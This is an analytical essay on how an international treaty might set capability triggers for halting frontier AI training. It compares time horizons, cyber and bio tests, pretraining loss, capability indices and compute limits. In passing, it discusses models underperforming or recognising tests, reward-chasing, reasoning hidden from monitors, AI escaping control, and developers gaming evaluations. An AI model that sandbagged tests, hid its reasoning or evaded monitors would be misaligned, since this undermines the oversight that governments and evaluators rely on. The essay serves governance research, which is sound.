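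These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If researchers' work were weighted twice as heavily as experiments, the same x would imply a factor of only about 3 to 5. Other evidence from Anthropic gives a looser bound. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, although Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original horizon study, calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled researchers' output if code quality had not fallen, but he says others at METR disagree.

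### The 40-hour milestone and the expenditure horizon

In four of the interviews, researchers used task horizons to describe the path to automated AI research. They expected AI to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. One said that if the trend held, you could predict the date when AI would reach the 40-hour horizon. METR's latest figure for public models is 27 hours, only a little over half a doubling short of that. But a model could reach 40 hours on METR's software tasks well before it could carry out a 40-hour research project alone.

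A 40-hour software cutoff might also come too late to prevent a doubling of AI progress but before AI runs research by itself. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October, while the best public models were still short of 40 hours in November, so the cutoff would not have prevented the doubling unless Anthropic's internal models were already past 40 hours. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI working without human help could not yet add much to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

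In a July 2026 note, METR also proposed a measure for research work, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to make cheap gains early and then run out of ideas, so below that budget they achieve more than people for the same money, and above it they achieve less. Unlike a time horizon, the measure gives credit for partial progress and counts the computing power used for experiments as a cost.

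METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had agents try to improve on a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, which would pay for 20 hours of human work, enough for an improvement of a little over 1%.

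METR concluded that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on NanoGPT. This is compatible with the doubling at Anthropic, because the expenditure horizon excludes work that people and AI do together. A treaty that measured only what AI does alone could miss most of the acceleration so far.

If agents became better value than people at every budget, there would be no expenditure horizon left to measure. METR notes that if this happened across frontier research, many definitions would count AI research as automated. A treaty that used this as its trigger would impose the halt only after the event it was meant to prevent. A cutoff in dollars would come sooner, but it would need fixed prices because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

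### Whether engineering skill leads to automated research

The main objection to measuring research tasks is that current suites mostly test engineering. Chan and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks, which largely leave out proposing ideas and deciding which to pursue, on these grounds. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both. Limited computing power also came up in eleven interviews. If experiments already occupy all of a company's chips, a thousand extra AI researchers would mostly have to wait to run their own.

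The doubling at Anthropic answers part of this objection. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strongest version of the compute bottleneck view, which holds that extra labour achieves little unless compute growth speeds up too. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

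AI can speed up research without good judgment as long as people are still there to supply it. Models are also improving at less clearly specified work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These were still coding tasks, but a treaty suite could test judgment more directly by asking models which of two research ideas will work better. Researchers can check the answer by trying both, and Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI sometimes outperformed human experts at such predictions.

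### General competence

An AI could be an excellent researcher and still be unable to operate independently. To stay out of human control for long, it would have to obtain money and computers, deal with people and recover from unexpected problems. To replace people in most jobs, it would have to cope with unclear instructions and ordinary office software. Anyone who mainly fears these outcomes has good reason to measure messy work and computer use, because a model that fails at them cannot yet bring those outcomes about, however well it programs.

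Coding skill has been a poor guide to this kind of competence. When the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on software tasks, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that models could not reliably do even low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. A software trigger might therefore halt training because of a model that programs very well but is still a poor assistant. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that society might automate AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal".

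However, these skills have developed later than software skills, so the halt may come too late. In the earlier illustrations, screen tasks reached a 40-hour cutoff 11 to 20 months after software tasks did. AI companies could spend those months using powerful automated researchers, which would also speed up progress on the lagging skills. If the researchers doubled the pace of that progress, governments would have ten months to respond instead of 20. An escaped AI might not need every skill, since it could pay people to do the work that was hard for it.

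Supporters could reply that a lower cutoff for screen tasks than for software, such as four hours instead of 40, would keep the halt from coming late. But the parties would have little basis for choosing the number. METR judged in 2025 that an AI with a 20-hour software horizon could not yet run independently of people, and no known study includes a similar judgment for screen tasks.

Forecasts are also weaker for messy work. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Those two measures use tidy, checkable tasks, so they give little indication of whether progress on messy work is accelerating too.

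### Cyber and biological skills

An AI that can neither automate research nor act independently could still do great harm if someone used it as a weapon. Cyberattacks are the clearest current case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every completed run. AISI had not planted any weaknesses in that network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

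The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows what the models can do, which is what a capability trigger measures, but members of the public might not be able to get the same help from them.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research used METR's method to measure time horizons for cyber skills, with the help of ten security professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had cyber horizons of about three hours, while Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's software tasks was about 12 hours. Cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Going from three hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings, or 37 months at the slower rate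 and 21 at the faster one.

Even the faster rate may be out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

Cyber horizons also depend on how many tokens an agent may use, tokens being the fragments of words that models read and write. Lyptus allowed two million. AISI has found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than standard tests allow. A well-funded attacker could therefore get a model to complete longer tasks than its official horizon indicates.

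How much harm a skill can do may depend little on how long the task takes a person. An attacker might need weeks to break into one company and an hour to break into another that had missed a software update, and could do the same damage to both. In biology, a major concern is how much an AI improves an amateur's chances of success, and one short answer might help more than a week of analysis. No published task horizon for dangerous biological work is known. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models are rapidly passing expert baselines in the security-related fields it covers, but, as Righetti argues, passing a test does not prove a model is dangerous.

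A pass-or-fail test seems to fit these dangers better than a cutoff in hours. The parties could agree to halt once a model breaks into a specified, well-defended network. For biology, they could run a controlled trial on a harmless stand-in task and halt if novices with AI did much better than novices without it.

Time horizons would still be useful for warning, because a developer's models can go from failing a test to passing it in one step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A horizon measured on easier and harder tasks might have shown the change coming. The parties could use the horizon to decide when to prepare and the pass-or-fail test to decide when to stop.

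A training halt may be the wrong remedy for some hazardous skills, since it would leave the dangerous model in use. Companies can instead block harmful requests or limit who has access. These restrictions work only until someone publishes a similar model that anyone can download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable downloadable model at the time of testing, was four to seven months behind the frontier. Restrictions on the leading models may not work for much longer than that, unless a halt also stops the developers who are catching up.

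### The last skill to be automated

AI research requires many skills, and companies will need people as long as AI lacks even one that is essential. If AI could write and run every experiment but not choose which to run, human researchers would still direct the work. The slowest essential skill to develop therefore determines when the research is fully automated, which is the argument for measuring that skill. A halt based on it would be the least likely to give up the benefits of AI while people were still in charge.

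Research can become much faster before that point, however. Suppose AI takes over a share a of a researcher's work and does that part s times as fast. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, the researcher's overall speed rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is almost instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
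| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A researcher who still had to do a tenth of the work could be up to ten times as productive, about the increase that Cotra infers at Anthropic. A test of the remaining tenth might show no progress while productivity rose. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A treaty that measured only the last skill that AI acquired would fail to account for the same possibility. It would also leave no margin for error, because the halt would begin just as companies stopped needing people.

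Drafters would also struggle to predict which skill AI will master last. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether AI lacked creativity or the ability to recognise a good idea. In early 2025, inaccurate clicking seemed to be a major obstacle to computer use, but it mattered much less by the following year. If the drafters chose the wrong skill, AI might master it early and trigger a needless halt, or master it long after people had lost control.

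Drafters could add some margin by triggering the halt when AI first makes a significant contribution to model training without human help. AI would reach that point well before it could do everything, and the "signs of life" at Anthropic suggest that the point may be close. But experts would have to decide which contributions were significant, and companies would want to keep most of the evidence confidential.

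### What an early or late halt would cost

A halt that comes too early deprives people of better medicines, tools and services that more capable AI might have provided. It could also discredit the agreement if no danger appeared, making governments less willing to stop a second time. A halt that comes too late may achieve nothing. The balance differs between the four kinds of task:

| Tasks measured | Cost of halting too early | Cost of halting too late |
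|---|---|---|
| AI research | The world loses better engineering tools that still depended on people | Progress outruns oversight and brings other dangers forward |
| Messy work and computer use | The world loses useful assistants that could not have acted independently | Companies may already have automated much of their research |
| Cyber and biological skills | Defenders and scientists lose better tools when access limits might have been enough | Dangerous models spread, and nobody can recall the copies |
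| The last skill to be automated | Fairly little, because most of the useful skills already exist | People may no longer be able to enforce a halt |

A government can compare the two triggers with a rough calculation. Suppose that waiting for a screen-task trigger instead of a software trigger allows 20 more months of frontier progress. If the government considers a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as a month without that progress, waiting is worthwhile only if it adds less than two percentage points to the risk. If it considers a catastrophe 10,000 times as bad, the limit is 0.2 percentage points. The calculation treats all months as equally valuable and assumes that the halt would hold, but it shows why two governments with the same test results might want different triggers.

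The case for measuring AI research tasks depends on whether faster research is dangerous in itself, with or without runaway growth. Davidson thinks the evidence leaves open whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Even if it did not, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he believes the world could not handle. If computing limits cancelled most of that gain, or if oversight improved as quickly as research did, a research trigger would halt training for little benefit.

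General competence is the better measure if the parties believe that an AI needs it to escape or replace people, and that research automation will not produce it too quickly for them to react. They should prioritize cyber and biological tests if they expect misuse to do the most harm and do not trust companies' safeguards. Measuring the last skill makes sense only if an early halt would be nearly as burdensome as a late one and the parties could stop almost immediately.

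The parties must also consider how closely each test matches the harm they fear. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the underlying risk. The mismatch is smallest for cyber skills, because breaking into a realistic network is close to the harm itself. It is much larger for AI research, where several uncertain steps separate a good score from a loss of control. Research tasks still look like the best basis for a cutoff in hours, since the acceleration at Anthropic came before AI could work alone on the most important parts of training. Pass-or-fail tests of hazardous skills could supplement that cutoff, because an attacker need not wait for automated research.

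Recent disputes over Anthropic's own thresholds show why a trigger needs a margin. One threshold is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it in its stock-market filing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months later. At twice the earlier pace, AI would make eight months' worth of progress in four months, and governments arguing over a rival's models would probably take longer to agree.

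## Training to the tasks, and limits that do not depend on a domain

A trigger would also change what developers build. Long task horizons impress customers and investors, but under a treaty the developer nearest the cutoff would benefit from a short one. Every trend measured so far comes from companies that wanted their models to do well, and these trends may not continue once some companies want their models to do badly.

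### Training on what a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, so the tasks easiest for inspectors to score are also the easiest to train on. Time horizons on these tasks can therefore rise faster than general ability.

Some evidence suggests this has happened. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. In April 2026, Epoch AI analysed four measures and noted that the three that had accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and developers have deliberately sought improvement. It warned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

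The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although a program can check those tasks too. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, acceleration depends on whether developers train for a task, and automatic checking only makes that training easier. But the analysis could have missed a change because it had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

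In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but each company's growth rate doubled only once. Anthropic's speed-up might therefore have happened because it began large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, and AI-assisted research might have contributed less than METR supposed.

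For parties that fear automated research, a real gain in programming is worth detecting, whatever caused it. Practice on close copies of the test is a bigger problem, because it can raise the score without improving much else. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published a description of every HCAST task. A developer could write similar tasks or buy them from companies that sell training data. If such practice doubled a model's odds of success at every task length, its horizon would be 2.2 times as long, a gain equal to about four months of progress.

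### Building around a limit

The same arithmetic applies to lowering a horizon. A developer that halved its model's odds of success on the measured tasks could reduce an 80-hour horizon to 36 hours, just under a 40-hour cutoff, while improving the model in every other field.

Something similar may already have happened by accident. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours and on none of those between two and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and that Anthropic had avoided training on cyberattack skills because they are dangerous. If this guess about Anthropic's motives is right, a precaution in one field shortened the model's horizon on the whole suite.

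Models' abilities also vary between fields without any treaty. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on the benchmark, which covers eleven professional fields, but judged it bad at software engineering. A treaty that measured only software would have underrated the model's overall ability.

Holding a model back costs money if customers pay for the missing skill. Programming is one of the main things AI companies sell, so evading a software limit this way would be expensive, while evading a limit on a skill nobody buys would cost almost nothing. But a developer has cheaper options than selling a model that programs poorly. It could train two specialist models, each below the cutoff, and use them together, or add the missing skill with a short burst of training after the inspectors had left.

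The treaty could deal with the first of these by testing whatever combination of models a company uses. For the second, inspectors could give every model some training on public practice tasks before testing it on sealed ones. A model that only lacked practice should improve quickly. Models may also underperform when tested, even if their developers don't intend it.

### Secret tasks and rival scorers

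Keeping the tasks secret is the obvious way to prevent training on them, but a government that may have to halt its own companies will want to see the test first. Secret tasks could have faulty scoring programs or unclear instructions, and Qian's audit of computer-use benchmarks shows that such faults are common. The tasks could also favour one country's programming tools.

Publishing the tasks also has a drawback, because developers can train models on them. METR had to ask Anthropic whether Claude Opus 4.6 had been trained on the public tasks it did so well on, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept the company's word.

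One compromise is to reveal the tasks after the test. Each side could write half of them and keep them sealed until the day of the test. Beforehand, the two sides would exchange a digital fingerprint of each task, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. After the test, they would reveal all the tasks, let each side challenge faulty ones, recalculate the horizon and retire the set. Governments would then see the tasks, but only after being bound by them.

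Rotation on this scale looks feasible. Two human attempts at each of fifty 40-hour tasks take 4,000 hours. Replacing all fifty every 3.6 months, or once per doubling, would take about 13,300 hours a year, the work of seven full-time people. Preventing leaks and false timings is harder. The people who time the tasks have to see them and could leak them. A government that wanted its rival to halt could also overstate how long its own tasks take, since longer recorded times produce longer horizons. Fitting a separate horizon to each side's half of the tasks would reveal a large discrepancy, but not which side was right. Each new set is also a new suite, so some sealed tasks would have to carry over to make results comparable between rounds.

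Rivals could agree on scores much more easily in some domains than in others:

| Tasks | How rivals could agree on the score | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs and mathematical constructions | Each side runs its own checker | That no person helped the model |
| Software | Both sides run the same tests | That the developer had not seen the tasks |
| Screen tasks | Both sides inspect the final files and records | That the copied websites and programs behave normally |
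| Breaking into a network | The model either reaches the target or does not | That neither side learns attack methods from the other |
| Research judgment | A panel of experts from both sides votes | The experts |

Mathematics comes out best, but proving a theorem is weak evidence that a model could run a company's research. Software is the most practical choice among tasks more closely related to the danger.

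Even perfect scoring solves only part of the problem, because it is much easier to prove that a model can do a task than that it can't. A correct proof shows that a state's model can produce one, but a failed attempt shows very little, since the state may have a better model or may not have tried. Because a cutoff lets a party continue only if its model fails, inspectors have another reason to test companies' internal models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. It warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or their findings don't influence decisions. Between rival states, such access could also let evaluators steal company secrets.

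### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the parties measured something that was not a task. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested such a measure on 22 November 2026. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

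L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is 50%. Perplexity is e^L, which is 2 in this example, the same as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

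*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many methods used to build AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one process. Measuring loss doesn't require timing humans on tasks. Loss has kept falling while benchmarks have gone out of date, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which partly answers MIRI's worry that abilities become known too late. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics begin to emerge below 0.8.

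Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so another drop of about the same size would bring the loss to about 0.70, the top of that range.

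The proposal is for an agreement between companies, though states could adopt the same measure. The parties would first have to agree on units, because loss is usually an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

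OpenAI used its own code as the test text. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so the curve might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested openly available models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the type of text made little difference. This is encouraging for a treaty, because rival states could each supply recent text and repeat the calculation, and few task suites are as easy to refresh.

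### Similar loss, different ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives these figures. The ability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

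| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measures on its own data in its own units. Within each company, the ranking by loss sometimes contradicts the ranking by ability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A treaty that tracked only loss would have recorded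 hardly any progress while METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise their loss on purpose, by changing the last phase of pretraining or adding a second training objective, without weakening the finished model or customers noticing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so crude, and they worry more about subtler cases, such as a company that adopts a new training objective for reasons that may or may not be honest.

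The third objection is that capping pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it.

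Ivanov's study of 19 openly available reasoning models suggests that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 index points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to the leading companies. These companies would also respond to a cap by moving money and chips into reinforcement learning, so the true reduction might be smaller. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could extend.

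They are more concerned about what happens during the pause. Unless the agreement also restricts research, companies will keep discovering better training methods that they are not allowed to use. If the limit is relaxed, or one company breaks it, all of that progress can take effect at once. A halt triggered by a task horizon would have the same weakness.

### Kaplan's alternative and Amodei's call for pacing

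Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work people still do. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

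Both companies' proposals follow a wider call for "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company leaders made that call in September 2026, with embedded evaluators as the first step. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks. He has also suggested that the company wait after training each new internal model before using it for research on AI capabilities. Evaluators could check Kaplan's measures during that wait.

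A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so it needs no cutoff, and it gives the parties time to test for whatever they fear. But it depends on knowing what a company does with its models internally. It also only delays progress, so a government that wants a halt would still need a condition for triggering one.

### A single score for general ability

The overall measure that Kaplan has in mind is something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Epoch AI introduced the method in late 2025, it combined around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. No model had taken every test. The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and then finds the values that best fit all the known scores:

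expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one a unit below should score 27%. A weak model and a very weak one may both score zero on a hard benchmark, but an easier benchmark will separate them. Models tested on both benchmarks link the two scales.

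This curve has the same shape as METR's, but difficulty is estimated from how the models performed, so nobody has to time a person. The statistical error is also smaller. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The best score rises by about 16.6 points a year, so that interval covers a little over four months of progress. In METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was 11 times as many hours as the lower end, or about a year of progress at current growth. It is also harder for a company to understate a model's capability on the index than on loss. Kaplan argues that a company could lower its score only by making its product worse or by lying about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

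The index's makers decide which fields matter through their choice of benchmarks, without a vote. Fields with more benchmarks count for more, as do benchmarks with steep slopes. Suppose a model's ability is 160 in programming and 140 in everything else. If 30 of 40 similar benchmarks test programming, its index is about 155. If only ten do, it is about 145, a difference equivalent to seven months of progress. Epoch AI describes the index as concentrated in programming and mathematics.

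Two versions of the index already give different scores for the same model. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's version and 169.9 on Anthropic's, which also uses internal benchmarks and tests Claude models in their best internal setup. The gap equals more than five months of progress. With a cutoff of 165, the model would have triggered a halt under Anthropic's version but not under Epoch AI's.

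Different mixes of benchmarks usually rank models in much the same order, but the distances between models can still change. A treaty would depend on those distances because a cutoff is a point on the scale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar index to estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper at a given quality, then removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price trend, originally a fall of 0.73 log points a year, changed by 0.49 because the distances between models had changed.

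Choosing the benchmarks openly, field by field, would at least let everyone see what goes into the number. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) do this for commercial value in *GDPx*. They cover fields such as chip design, biology and law, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance because they expect frontier AI to earn less there. Treaty negotiators would choose according to danger instead, and would again argue over which tasks to include and how much each should count.

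### Limits on compute

Compute limits, which most proposed agreements use, avoid the argument over tasks. MIRI adds that a developer is less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability threshold. A state that cheats also needs a lot of hardware or time. MIRI estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take 730 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in its draft treaty.

Two rival states could therefore enforce a compute limit without agreeing on what AI can do or what counts as dangerous. Neither would have to show the other its models or tests, and no developer could meet the limit by training a model to do badly on tests.

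The drawback of a compute limit is that compute does not measure ability. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now would produce a model as capable as a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year, and the parties would have to divide it by six annually to hold ability steady. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would restrict research as well. Monitored training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, so inspectors would have to read the code.

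Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the size of pretraining runs would fit badly as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. The figures that Anthropic released in December support this warning. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. California's and New York's frontier AI laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single run above that threshold. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute as a measure because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

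A limit could instead apply to what companies do with their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work and cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. This would slow experiments as well as large training runs, so more efficient algorithms would be harder to find. They acknowledge that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The parties would need to agree on which work counts as improving capabilities. This dispute would be much like the one over tasks, but inspectors could settle it from company records without testing a model.

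Someone also has to choose the compute limit. MIRI set its limit low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI. Governments that wanted a higher limit would need evidence that models trained just under it were safe, and they could get that evidence only by testing what those models can do.
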